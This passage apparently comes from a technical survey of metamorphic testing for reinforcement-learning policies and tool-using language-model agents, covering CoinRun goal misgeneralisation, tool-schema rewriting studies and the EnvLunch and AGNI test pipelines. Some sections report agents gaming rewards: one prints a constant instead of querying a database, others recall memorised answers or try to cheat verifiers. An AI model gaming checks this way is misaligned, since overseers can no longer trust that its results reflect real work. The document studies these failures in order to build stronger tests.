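If two observations differ only in irrelevant features, the policy should choose the same action for both. Some symmetries require a different but corresponding action. A standard example is CartPole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. If the pole is falling to the right, the policy should push the cart right, and in the mirror-image state it should push the cart left.

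The general theory uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. An MDP homomorphism maps one MDP onto another, often smaller, one while preserving its structure. As van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, define it, the homomorphism consists of a map σ on states and, for each state s, a map αₛ on actions. Using bars for the second MDP, they must satisfy two conditions:

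R̄(σ(s), αₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

P̄(σ(s′) | σ(s), αₛ(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summed over every s″ with σ(s″) = σ(s′).

The map may merge two states only if corresponding actions earn the same reward and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities.

A CartPole state consists of the cart's position, the pole's angle and their two velocities. In the state (0.3, 0.05, 0, 0.1), the cart is right of centre and the pole is falling to the right. The mirror image of this state is (−0.3, −0.05, 0, −0.1). The map σ sends both to the same abstract state, and the action maps pair "push right" in the first with "push left" in the second. A tester can run the policy from each state and compare how long the pole stays up. If the pole stays up for 400 steps from one state and 40 from the other, the policy has a fault.

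The test should compare outcomes, because comparing actions can raise false alarms. When the cart is at the centre and the pole is upright and at rest, the state is its own mirror image. A perfectly symmetric policy must push left and right with equal probability there, but a policy that always pushes left in that state does equally well. Van der Pol and colleagues rely on a theorem that corresponding state-action pairs have the same best achievable reward, but the theorem doesn't require every optimal policy to be symmetric. Comparing an agent's tool calls instead of its final states can raise false alarms for the same reason.

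A homomorphism is also stricter than a metamorphic relation, because every step must correspond, not only the correct final states. It therefore yields an invariance relation. Disabling the "Pay" button in the Northwind task breaks the homomorphism, because one of the old actions no longer has an effect.

Van der Pol and colleagues built symmetries into their networks, which learned faster than ordinary networks on CartPole, a grid world and the video game Pong, but had a much smaller advantage on Breakout. They chose the symmetries by hand. Computing symmetries exactly is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical up to relabelling, even when all the rules of the environment are known. Many tasks have only approximate symmetries, and *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) reviews methods that replace the yes-or-no conditions with a distance between states.

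### The moved coin

In every CoinRun level described so far, the coin was at the right-hand end, so running to the right was enough to get it. A policy could solve 98 percent of unseen levels without having learned anything about coins, and adding more levels with the coin in the same place could not distinguish it from a policy that had learned to seek the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The policies still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

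In metamorphic terms, this is an output-changing relation. The correct final state has the character at the coin, so when g moves the coin, h moves the character's correct final position to match. Ordinary level generation varied almost everything except the coin's placement at the end of the level.

The raw success rate understates the problem, because a character running right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels. Their trained policy got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline that moved or jumped to the right at random.

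Instead of learning to "run right", the policy might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the policy went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Separating two goals that look the same in training can take more than one altered environment, and the candidate goals have to call for different behaviour in each.

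Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that policies trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze where the policy had to find a piece of cheese, which they placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner. There, however, policies kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

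In another of their mazes, the altered environment had no defined correct outcome. The policy learned to reach a yellow line and was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the policy to seek lines, and the training reward doesn't determine that. A tester has to specify the intended goal before calling such a change a metamorphic relation.

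### Relaxation relations

A policy that crashes may have had no way to avoid crashing, so counting crashes exaggerates the number of faults. Finding out which crashes were avoidable seems to require an optimal policy for comparison. Enişer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (2025), which includes the 2022 paper *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, avoids this requirement by comparing a state with an easier version of itself.

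The exact definition of relaxation uses a random seed to fix all the chance events in a run. A state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy starting from s, some policy starting from t succeeds under every seed where the first policy succeeds. For example, removing a car from the road ahead relaxes a driving task, because a driver who avoided every car before can make the same moves and avoid the remaining ones.

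Let F(s) be the tested policy's probability of failure from s, and F*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the policy fails more often from the easier state t than from s, then

F*(t) ≤ F*(s) ≤ F(s) < F(t).

The first inequality follows from the definition of relaxation, the second follows from the definition of F*, and the third is what the tester observed. Together they imply that some policy would do better from t than the tested one, so the tester has found an avoidable failure without computing F*.

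Enişer tested trained policies on three games. On a two-lane highway, removing a car made the state easier. In a moon-landing game, lowering the ground gave the lander more time, and for a two-legged robot, smoothing the terrain made it easier to keep its balance. Of these changes, removing a car is the most certain to make the state easier. A lander that touches down softly on high ground would still be in the air over lower ground, so the relation holds only if the extra moves needed to complete the descent can be made safely.

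The testing program builds a pool of varied states by taking random actions. For each state where the policy fails, it generates up to 500 slightly harder versions, for instance by adding a car, and looks for one where the policy does better. The highway game is small enough for Enişer to compute the optimal failure probability and check the method against it. The method found an average of 631.6 faulty states per testing session, compared with 650.1 for the exact check. In the other two games, a limited search showed that at least half of the policies' failures were unavoidable, so a plain failure count would have been badly misleading.

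The changes have to be small. If a policy succeeds in heavy traffic, it is unlikely to crash on an empty road, so comparing these two extremes rarely exposes a fault. This is a partial exception to Segura and colleagues' finding that relations expose more faults when the two executions differ as much as possible. Recent work on testing policies in this way includes *Gimitest* (2026), which includes metamorphic relations in a general tool for testing policies, and *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), which uses relations between states and actions to express knowledge about a task.

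### What carries over to language-model agents

Relaxation relations carry over well, and they give testers something to require of path-changing relations, where equal success rates are too much to ask. The original Northwind task is a relaxation of the version with the "Pay" button disabled, since the separate payments screen works in both. If the agent pays INV-17 in 18 of 20 runs without the button and only 11 of 20 with it, at least some of the failures with the button were probably avoidable. The required relation is

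p(T) ≥ p(g(T)),

which is weaker than equality but still testable.

The Northwind agent that always pays the largest invoice closely resembles the moved-coin case. A thousand generated accounts would not expose this behavior if the latest invoice were also the largest in each one, but swapping the two invoices' dates would. The simple baseline is just as useful for language-model agents, because an agent that does nothing passes many of τ-bench's airline tasks.

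The dynamics of office software are harder to know. Stone and colleagues could guarantee that a new background did not change the physics because their program controlled both. In office software, even renaming a file can break a link or a search, so the tester has to check for such side effects.

Game simulators are also easy to reset. Enişer's method requires placing the simulator in any chosen state and fixing its random seed, and it estimates each failure probability from 30 runs. With up to 500 harder versions of each state, checking one state can take about 15,000 runs, though the average check took about ten seconds in the highway and moon-landing games. At a minute per run, a language-model agent would need more than ten days for 15,000 consecutive runs. Testers can copy a database to restore its starting state, but they usually can't fix every source of randomness in a hosted model,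 and a live service may not allow resets.

Exact symmetries are rare outside physics and games. Flipping a CartPole state loses no information, whereas renaming a file from "northwind-march" to "scan-0417" removes a clue to its contents. The correct payment is unchanged, but an agent may now have to open the file to identify it. A drop in success could then reflect a harder task rather than an unjustified reliance on names.

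Testers also have weaker grounds for calling a test case "unseen" when the agent is a language model. Cobbe and colleagues knew which levels each policy had trained on, but testers rarely know what was in a language model's training data. Developers can add to this uncertainty by also training the model on varied tool schemas or altered environments. A generated account may have new details but still follow a pattern that appeared many times in training.

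Language-model agents have one advantage over the CoinRun policies because they are told the goal. The CoinRun policies were trained only on reward, which did not show whether the coin or the right-hand wall mattered. If an agent is instructed to "pay the most recent unpaid Northwind invoice" and pays the largest one instead, the tester can call that an error without guessing what the training was meant to teach.

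## The view that equivalent interfaces should give the same outcome

Suppose an update to the accounting software in the Northwind example renames the payment tool, merges it with the refund tool and rewrites its description. Paying an invoice still means the same thing. On the invariance view, an agent that could pay INV-17 with the old tools should be able to pay it with the merged one, and a lower success rate is a defect in the agent.

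In the notation T = (d, s₀, U, v), this change affects only the tools U. The instruction, initial state and verifier stay the same, so h is the identity and the tester can check directly whether p(g(T)) = p(T).

The main argument for this view is that different outcomes on equivalent interfaces can show that the agent has learned a shortcut. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) describes this problem as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happens to work during training. If training always presents the same tools under the same names, a policy that reads the tool descriptions and a policy that picks the familiar name make the same calls and earn the same reward. Song and colleagues found the same ambiguity in game policies that watched a timer. Changing the interface while keeping the task the same distinguishes the two tool-using policies.

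A further practical argument is that interfaces change after an agent is deployed. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) examined 11 entries in the official changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six were changes to documentation, examples or parameters, three added or consolidated neighbouring tools, and two were larger restructurings.

### Nine ways to rewrite a tool schema

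In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the invariance view on eleven models. They call differences in success across equivalent tool schemas "schema bias". Their simulated environment has 168 operations and 2,748 tasks across 12 areas, such as home heating, car navigation and calendars. Each task is a single request that takes one to six calls under the original, or native, schema.

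Nine operators rewrite that schema. The table shows each one applied to "set_thermostat", a tool that takes a zone, a mode and a temperature. The last column gives the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on all 2,748 tasks.

| Operator | What happens to "set_thermostat" | Calls per action | Qwen3-4B success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (native schema) | Unchanged | 1 | 77 |
| Merge | Becomes one option of a single tool, "execute" | 1 | 36 |
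| Split | Becomes one tool per mode, such as "set_thermostat_mode_heat" | 1 | 76 |
| Nest arguments | Takes its three arguments inside one object | 1 | 77 |
| Rename | Becomes "fn_1748c5" | 1 | 75 |
| Strip descriptions | Loses its description | 1 | 78 |
| Reorder arguments | Lists temperature first and zone last | 1 | 78 |
| Transaction | Becomes five tools: one to open, three to write values, one to commit | 5 | 28 |
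| Reference resolution | Takes a code for the zone, which the agent must look up | 2 | 77 |
| Schema discovery | Disappears from the tool list until the agent asks for it | 2 at first, then 1 | 7 |

Suppose a user wants the upstairs heated to 21 degrees. Under the native schema, the agent calls `set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)`.

A full merge combines all 13 heating tools into one tool called "execute". To change the thermostat, the agent has to set the argument "operation" to "set_thermostat" and put the three values in fields named "set_thermostat::zone", "set_thermostat::mode" and "set_thermostat::temperature". The merged tool also has fields for the other 12 operations, and the environment rejects the call if the agent fills in any of those.

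Under the transaction protocol, the agent calls "begin_set_thermostat" and gets back a transaction number. It then sends the zone, the mode and the temperature in three separate calls, each with that number, and finally calls "commit_set_thermostat". The thermostat doesn't change until the commit.

An adapter between the agent and the environment decodes either version into the same native action. If a call doesn't fit the current schema, the adapter rejects it and returns an error, and the agent can try again.

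Liu and colleagues validated each variant before running any model on it. They translated the known correct actions for a task into the new schema, passed them through the adapter and checked that it returned the original actions. About 50,000 such checks exposed three mistakes in the conversion code.

A run succeeds if it executes exactly the correct native actions, in any order. This is stricter than comparing final states because it counts individual writes, but the same rule applies under every schema.

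### Relabelling, splitting and merging

Nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families attempted the tasks under 32 schemas, the native one and 31 variants. Two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted them under 13. Success rates ranged from 0 to 97 percent across weak and strong models, but individual models also varied widely. Gemma-4-12B fell from 79 percent under the native schema to zero with fully merged tools, and each closed model's success rate varied by 32 points depending on the schema.

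Relabelling had little effect on most models. Nesting arguments, reordering them or removing descriptions changed none of the nine open models' scores by more than 4 points. Meaningless tool names cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54 to 27 percent but changed every other open model's score by at most 3 points. Names and descriptions mostly duplicate each other, so an agent usually needs only one of them.

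Liu and colleagues found that removing descriptions lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 23 points on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls, because the benchmark's tools rely on them. That drop may reflect missing information rather than schema bias.

Splitting tools was also mostly harmless, even when it produced ten times as many, but merging them did more harm. Liu and colleagues report a median loss of 19 points from full merging across the nine open models, although their model-by-model figures give a median of 17. Qwen3.5-27B lost 1 point and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 70.

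The layout of the merged tool's arguments also affected scores. Putting all arguments in a single shared object, as in the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools), cut Qwen3.5-27B's score from 84 to 20 percent. Gemma-4-12B, which scored zero with the layout described above, lost only 3 points when each operation had its own object. But for the other eight open models, the layout described above lowered scores the least, and for five of those eight the shared object lowered them the most, so some layouts seem to be harder in general.

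Success also depends on which operations share a tool. With all 168 operations merged into twelve tools, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 60 percent of tasks when the operations were grouped by subject area and on 14 percent when they were grouped at random. Giving the groups informative names made little difference.

The closed models did worst on two variants that show the agent tools from all 12 areas at once, instead of the 13 to 18 tools in the relevant area. One variant merges the tools by area, and the other adds the area's name to each tool name. Adding the names barely changed Qwen3-4B's score, which was 71 percent with all 168 tools under their original names and 70 percent with the longer ones. If the closed models behave similarly, part of their 32-point swing comes from having to search a larger catalogue. That is still a failure of invariance, but it makes the comparison closer to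 a distractor test than to a relabelling test.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four existing benchmarks. Full merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73 to 6 percent on BFCL and from 47 to 17 percent on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. In these runs the adapter dropped invalid calls without an error message, so the agent could not correct itself. That probably explains some of the gap between these losses and the 1-point loss in the simulated environment.

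### Correct actions in the wrong format

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed runs into seven modes:

- repeating or asking for clarification until the run hits its step limit
- breaking the transaction protocol, for instance by never committing
- getting stuck after a rejected call
- calling a merged tool from the wrong group
- leaving out required actions
- taking extra actions
- passing wrong argument values

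The schema strongly affected how agents failed. With fully merged tools, agents mostly got stuck after rejected calls. Under schema discovery, they passed wrong arguments and no error appeared. Fixed rules assigned these failure labels, which matched the majority label from three language models in 77 percent of comparable cases. That agreement is high enough to describe overall patterns but not to judge a single run.

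Many of the rejected calls expressed the right action. For example, models often called the old tool "set_thermostat", although that name was now only a value of the "operation" argument. In another test, the adapter executed any call it could decode, even if it broke the current schema. This raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success with fully merged tools by 69 points, almost back to its native score. These runs are the best support for the invariance view, because the agent had chosen the right action and only got the format of the call wrong.

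A harness can catch many of these errors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a repair layer that checks each call against the current schema and, if the call is invalid, sends the model a list of the errors. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 200 BFCL tasks after adding outdated examples to the descriptions, altering parameters and adding three distractor tools. Success was 58.0 percent without repair and 80.5 percent with it. Asking the model again had little effect. The model failed 45 tasks that it had solved before the changes. All 45 failures were invalid or incomplete calls, and the repair layer fixed 33 of them.

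### Are longer protocols equivalent?

A critic could accept all of these numbers but object that some of the schemas are not equivalent. The transaction protocol reaches the same states as the native schema, but a task that takes three calls in the native schema takes fifteen in the protocol. The agent has more chances to make a mistake, so a lower score may only mean that the task is harder.

A rough calculation supports the critic. Qwen3-4B succeeds on 77 percent of tasks under the native schema. If each of the five transaction steps is as error-prone as the native call it replaces, and errors are independent, the model should succeed on about 0.77⁵, or 27 percent, under the transaction protocol. It succeeded on 28 percent. The close match is partly luck, because sending one value should be easier than sending three, but the extra steps could still account for the model's entire loss. When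 asked for a single operation in isolation, the model executed an action without a rejected call 97 percent of the time, which also suggests that errors build up over longer tasks.

However, extra steps don't always lower the success rate. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77 percent under the transaction protocol and 76 percent under the native schema. Extra steps also can't explain why Qwen3-4B scored 7 percent under schema discovery, which adds one call for each area the agent uses. When Liu and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to look up argument names instead of guessing them, its success rate rose to 52 percent. A similar sentence about the transaction protocol added only 6 points.

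Reference resolution is a more ambiguous case because the lookup tool accepts free text, so it may help match the user's words to an allowed value. Models that could handle the extra call scored at least as well as they did under the native schema.

The critic is right that the two kinds of schema need separate results. If a variant only relabels, splits or merges tools, each successful native call translates into exactly one new call, so the relation is an invariance relation. The three longer protocols are path-changing, because the agent needs a transaction number, a code or a list of arguments that its old calls don't provide. The requirement of equal success therefore doesn't apply to them. Without the longer protocols, almost all the evidence against Qwen3-4B comes from merging, since relabelling and splitting lower its score by at most 2 points.

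Testers need only a small set of tasks to find out which schemas are hard for a model, as long as the tasks are real. Liu and colleagues ranked each model's schemas by success on about 100 tasks and compared that with the ranking from the full set. The average rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 for tests based on isolated calls.

### Renamed tools and interface drift

Studies of renaming disagree sharply. AgentLM-7B, a model fine-tuned on recorded agent runs, shops in a simulated store called WebShop using two actions, "search" and "click". When Tajdini and colleagues renamed these "find" and "press", its average reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5 out of 100. When they used meaningless identifiers instead, it fell only to 75.7.

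Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EO-Gym*, found no such dependence. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, to answer questions about satellite images using 35 tools. When they renamed every tool at test time, pass@1 was 0.66, compared with 0.65 under the original names. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was also nearly the same, at 0.75 and 0.74. The model saw only the tools relevant to each task, so it had fewer tools to confuse than it would have had with the full catalogue.

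Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested three kinds of drift separately, using Qwen3.5-9B and 300 conversations from the DICE-Bench benchmark. Outdated examples in the descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and renamed or reordered parameters lowered it by 0.7. These differences are only four and two conversations, which is no real evidence of harm. Adding one distractor tool with an overlapping description lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, nearly as much as all three changes together. On BFCL, with heavier drift, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell only from 86.5 to 84.0 percent.

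Training probably explains much of the disagreement. AgentLM-7B was trained on WebShop with the same two action names, while recent general models were likely trained on a wide variety of tool schemas. The kinds of renaming also differed, and a new parameter name can suggest a different meaning, in which case the relation no longer holds.

Robustness to rewording is a poor predictor of robustness to new tools. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* tested robustness to rewording in seven models on 19 science, mathematics and economics problems, with no tools or environment. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable, with a score change of less than 0.05 in 79.6 percent of cases, but it lost 70 points in Liu and colleagues' study when its tools were merged. The text-only result is also weak evidence of stable reasoning, because the scores came from single runs and measured similarity to a reference solution,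 so two responses with different final answers could score about the same.

### Training on one interface or several

Training an agent on one interface can make it worse at using others. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained two Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The original schema had 13 tools. One altered schema renamed them, and the other also merged them into five. The same action looked like this under the three schemas:

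- `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`
- `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`
- `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`

With a minimal harness and GRPO, a common training method, the 7B model succeeded on 55.6 percent of tasks under the original schema, 54.3 percent after renaming and 2.7 percent after merging. Without any training, it succeeded on 13.5 percent with the merged tools. Even renaming reduced the 3B model's success rate, from 56.0 to 19.7 percent. Under a second training method, 81 percent of the 7B model's calls with the merged tools were invalid, and some were to tools that didn't exist, such as "GoToLocation".

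A more informative harness reduced the drop in scores. It gave fuller tool descriptions, listed the tools valid at each step and showed what the agent was carrying. With this harness, the 7B model trained with GRPO scored 77.9, 74.8 and 53.0 percent under the three schemas. Kim and colleagues used the same harness in training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from the extra information available during testing.

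The obvious remedy is to train on several schemas. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on the native schema alone or on a mixture of seven. Native-only training raised success from 36 to 47 percent with fully merged tools and from 7 to 13 percent under schema discovery. Training on the mixture, which included both variants, raised these rates to 79 and 75 percent. It also improved the native score by 4 points, whereas supervised training on a mixture lowered it by 8 points.

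These gains barely extended to kinds of change the model had not been trained on. In a separate supervised experiment, success rose by 14.6 points on the changes used in training, by 11.2 on a stronger version of one of them and by 8.8 on new combinations, but fell by 2.4 on new operators. Liu and colleagues also tested the reinforcement-learning model on the four existing benchmarks, where it gained an average of 3 points under the altered schemas it had trained on and 0.3 under the others.

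Tajdini and colleagues tried to train for invariance itself. Their method replaces tool names with neutral identifiers such as "function_01", then makes a second version of the tool list with new identifiers, a new order and a worse copy of every tool, for instance one marked as deprecated. Since a program builds the second list, it knows which tools correspond. Training on several interfaces normally rewards success on each one separately. This method also penalises the agent for choosing differently between the two lists:

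D(p′ ‖ p) = Σₐ p′(a) log(p′(a) / p(a)).

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent picks tool a from the first list, and p′(a) is the probability that it picks the corresponding tool from the second. Making no call counts as an option. The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It doesn't cover the call's arguments, which the agent learns only from the ordinary task reward.

Tajdini and colleagues tested the method on 2,501 BFCL tasks, using kinds of change they had left out of training. The table shows average success on the altered tasks.

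| Training | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Qwen3.5-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one interface | 40.6 | 76.4 |
| Several interfaces | 54.2 | 79.7 |
| Several interfaces with the penalty | 56.1 | 80.7 |

The gains extend to changes the agent wasn't trained on, but the penalty accounts for only 1 to 2 points of them. Most of the improvement comes from the varied interfaces and the neutral names, which the agent also needs at test time. When the identifiers "search" and "click" were swapped in WebShop, AgentLM-7B scored zero even after training with the penalty.

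For Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all the improvement over standard training came from tasks that offer two tools for the same job, one of them cheaper or faster. Success on these tasks rose from 60.2 to 73.0 percent. The benchmark accepts only the cheaper or faster tool, but the user states no preference, so it isn't clear that choosing the other one is a mistake. On the remaining altered tasks, the model with standard training already did about as well as on the original ones, so there was little sensitivity to remove.

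Tajdini and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-4B on τ²-bench, where tasks take many steps. The model trained with the penalty had the smallest gap between original and altered interfaces, but it was less successful on both. On the original retail tasks it scored 57.3, compared with 66.7 after standard training, and on the airline tasks 68.0, compared with 76.0. The margins of error were as large as 14 points on the airline tasks, so the lower scores may be due to chance, but the smaller gap is not evidence that the penalty improved the model.

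## The view that tests should change what the agent must do

An agent can perform almost equally well on two equivalent interfaces because it reads both carefully or because it reads neither. Suppose an agent has picked up the answer to the Northwind task, from training data or from notes it saved on an earlier run, and pays €1,250.40 against INV-17 without opening any records. It passes the original task and still passes when the tester renames the PDF, reorders the list, moves every date by 28 days or adds another supplier's invoice, because INV-17 is the right invoice every time. This agent is therefore perfectly robust by the standard p(g(T)) = p(T).

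Invariance tests catch cruder kinds of replay. An agent that always clicks the first row fails when the list order changes, and one that has memorised "INV-17" fails when the tester renames the invoice INV-83. These tests work only because the tester happened to change what the agent relied on. An agent that never checks payment status passes however much the tester varies names, layouts and dates. It fails when the tester marks INV-17 as paid, but that changes the correct payment, so it is no longer an invariance test. The game policies that ran past the moved coin had this kind of fault, which thousands of ordinary levels had not exposed.

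This is the main argument for output-changing and path-changing tests.

### Answers recalled instead of found

The argument matters because agents can sometimes succeed on several benchmarks without reading their environment. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about data files but withheld the files. Accuracy fell by 86.8 percent on DAEval, but by only 44.4 percent on DiscoveryBench and 40.5 percent on QRData. Guessing explains some of the remaining accuracy, since QRData includes multiple-choice questions. Nie and colleagues also suspect memorised answers and general knowledge of the subject. They dropped every task that at least three of five frontier models could solve without the data. A tester could apply the same filter before any metamorphic test, because a stable result means little if the agent can succeed with the records hidden.

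Search agents have a similar problem. BrowseComp is a benchmark of obscure questions meant to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without tools, correctly answered 44.5 percent of them in at least one of four attempts. The average for six models was 26.1 percent. When the same models could search a document collection with all the supporting evidence removed, the average dropped to 6.2 percent. In a related test, more than half of the agents' queries came from their own guesses rather than from what they had retrieved.

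The paper concludes that agents often use search to confirm what they already believe. The drop to 6.2 percent is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an agent that abandons a remembered answer after finding no support for it may be behaving sensibly, and because the collection still contained misleading documents. The scores without tools are stronger evidence.

*LiveBrowseComp* then introduces 335 new questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With tools, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2 percent, compared with 72.1 on BrowseComp, and DeepSeek v3.2 scored 37.6, compared with 51.4. The paper reports a typical drop of 25 to 40 points, although its scores for individual models give drops of 14 to 36. Greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop, since human searchers solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp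 questions they tried and 31 percent of the new ones. The comparison still uses two separate sets of questions, whereas a metamorphic version would edit the stored web pages so that the same question has a new answer.

### Building an output-changing test

For the Northwind task, a tester can build an output-changing test in four steps:

1. Find a fact that the correct outcome depends on. In the instruction, "most recent", "unpaid" and "Northwind" each point to one.
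2. Alter that fact everywhere the environment records it. If INV-17 is now paid, the ledger needs an earlier payment of €1,250.40, or the records will contradict each other and the agent could reasonably stop and ask.
3. Compute the new correct final state, which here has one new payment of €980.00 against INV-09.
4. Replay the actions that solved the original task and check that the verifier now rejects the result. Then check that it accepts a corrected sequence.

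If the old actions still pass, either the outcome never depended on the changed fact or the verifier is too loose. How they fail also matters. An accounting system that blocks duplicate payments returns an error, so an agent that didn't check the payment status can still correct its mistake. If the system accepts duplicates, the agent has to check the status before it pays.

Each alteration exposes a different fault:

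| Alteration | New correct payment | Agent that now fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mark INV-17 as paid | INV-09, €980.00 | One that never checks payment status |
| Swap the two invoices' dates | INV-09, €980.00 | One that pays the largest unpaid invoice |
| Assign INV-17 to another supplier | INV-09, €980.00 | One that pays the newest unpaid invoice from anyone |
| Correct INV-17 to €1,190.00 | INV-17, €1,190.00 | One that recalls the old amount |

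No single row catches all four agents. Other facts can matter too, such as a clock that has passed the deadline for a discount.

*EnvLunch* automates the construction for database queries. A program composes a random query, executes it and shows the agent only the result. The agent then has to write a query that produces that result. Suppose the hidden query counts unpaid invoices and returns 40. The agent could cheat by submitting a query that just prints 40. Executing both queries in *EnvLunch*'s altered copies of the database exposes this, because all but the smallest tables lose 30 percent of their rows. In one copy the true count might be 28, and the printed 40 is wrong. The reward is proportional to the worst agreement across the copies,

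minₖ m(q̂(Eₖ), q(Eₖ)),

where q is the hidden query, q̂ is the agent's query, Eₖ is the k-th altered copy and m is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the two results agree. The program discards any hidden query whose result stays the same in every copy, since a printed constant would pass.

Training Qwen3.5 without the altered copies lowered its accuracy on 208 held-out tasks from 28.1 to 16.8 percent, while training with them raised it to 46.1 percent. When trained without the copies, the agent stopped querying the database, and every query it submitted was a constant. The reward also included a bonus for finishing in fewer turns, which presumably further encouraged the agent to print the answer.

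This check doesn't work for most agent tasks. A correct query is a general method that keeps working when the data change, but the correct actions for the Northwind task name INV-17 and should fail once that invoice is paid. To find out whether the agent's method is general, the tester has to rerun the agent in the altered environment.

### AGNI

Path-changing tests need a similar procedure, because after a random change to the environment the usual solution may still work, or the task may become impossible. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a pipeline that modifies Linux terminal tasks. It keeps the instruction and the success criterion but breaks something that an earlier solution relied on.

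In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background and then train a model. Agents usually launch the server with nohup, a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI adds a script that intercepts nohup and refuses the launch, but the agent can still start the server without nohup. One run of GPT-5.4-mini read the log, stopped using nohup and passed all three tests. Another run of the same model kept retrying nohup and failed all three.

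Some of the changes produce no error message. In a task where the agent must count errors and warnings in log files, AGNI stores the same logs in a different text encoding, so ordinary searches find nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious but repeated the same kind of search and reported them anyway.

GPT-5.5 fills every model role in the pipeline, which works as follows:

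1. The model attempts each original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. An analysis of those runs lists the assumptions behind them, such as a writable folder or a particular version of a program. The assumptions concern what the agent observes, which tools it can use, what it is allowed to do, and how the environment responds.
3. The model proposes five changes for each relevant type of assumption. AGNI removes near-duplicates and filters the rest by how easy they are to build and how much they should alter the agent's behaviour.
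4. The model builds the altered environment and writes an adapted solution, with one chance to repair mistakes.
5. AGNI keeps the change only if the adapted solution passes, the original reference solution fails, and at least one of eight new attempts by GPT-5.5 succeeds.
6. A final review of those attempts checks that every successful one adapted to the change. AGNI rejects the change if any attempt tried to cheat the verifier.

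Singh and colleagues call the resulting loss in pass@1 the adaptation gap:

Δ_adapt = P_base − P_novel.

P_base is the success rate in the original environment and P_novel is the rate in the altered one. The evaluation covered seven models, with five attempts at each version of a task, on 140 task pairs from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each table cell gives pass@1 in percent before and after the change.

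| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
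| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The average losses are 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 points, or 37, 41 and 29 percent of the original scores. The percentages allow a fairer comparison because a model that starts low has fewer points to lose. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the altered ones. On Endless Terminals, for example, GPT-5.4-mini started slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 and ended almost 13 points behind it.

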